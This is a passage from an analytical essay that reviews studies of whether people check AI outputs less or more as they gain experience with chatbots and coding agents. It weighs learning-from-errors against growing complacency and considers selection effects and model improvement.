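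In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who scored higher on AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The literacy questionnaire asked people to rate themselves, so those who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores. Overrating oneself could also help explain why the more AI-literate students in Hossain's study reported more checking. Neither study shows what would happen if people learned more about AI.

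Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and describes this as blind trust. But the website had a button for copying the whole problem, and giving ChatGPT the complete question is often the best way to ask. Participants could also have checked an answer by thinking it through, so a single prompt doesn't show that they accepted the answer without thought.

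There is less evidence about office work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers reported less cognitive effort when using generative AI. They could have put in less effort because they drafted less, even if they checked as much as before. To find out whether they checked less, a survey would have to ask about time spent verifying or, better, researchers would have to record that time.

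### Learning from errors or growing used to the answers

These observations fit two accounts of how practice affects reliance. In one, people learn where a model fails and check its work there. The interviewees who changed their habits after missing an error fit this account, as do the students who became warier over several semesters. The extra interruptions by experienced Claude Code users are weaker evidence for it, because these users may interrupt more only because they have moved away from approving each step.

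In the other account, a long run of good answers makes people stop checking. The growing use of automatic approval and the rising agreement with the news chatbot both fit this account. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers a mechanism: instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their thinking. But it finds that this particularly affects novices, which would be surprising if experience were the main cause.

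Both could happen to the same person. Someone who has been misled by an invented citation may check every reference from then on, yet stop checking dates because a wrong date has never caused her trouble. What she learns depends on which errors she discovers. A program that crashes reveals a mistake within seconds, while a false date in a report may go unnoticed for years. Programmers may therefore learn more from practice than people who use a chatbot for general facts. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, too, people followed wrong advice less often when they received immediate feedback and rewards for right answers.

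Differences between new and experienced users can also arise even if no one's behaviour changes. If people who find many errors give up on chatbots, those who remain will be the more trusting ones. If skilled and cautious people adopt chatbots first, long-standing users will look more careful than newcomers. Anthropic acknowledges that its long-standing users chose to join early and that it can't see those who left.

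Improvements in models further complicate the comparison. Suppose a user checks a random half of a model's answers and catches every error in those she checks. If 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, she accepts 10 false ones. A year later, she uses a better model that gets 5 of every 100 answers wrong, and she checks a random quarter of its answers, so she accepts about 4 false ones. Her lighter checking may be quite reasonable, since she now accepts fewer than half as many errors.

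Comparing new and long-standing users in the same week avoids part of this problem, because both groups have access to the same models. But the long-standing users learned on older models that made more mistakes. Even if long-standing users check more, people who start today may not develop the same habits, because they will see fewer errors to learn from.
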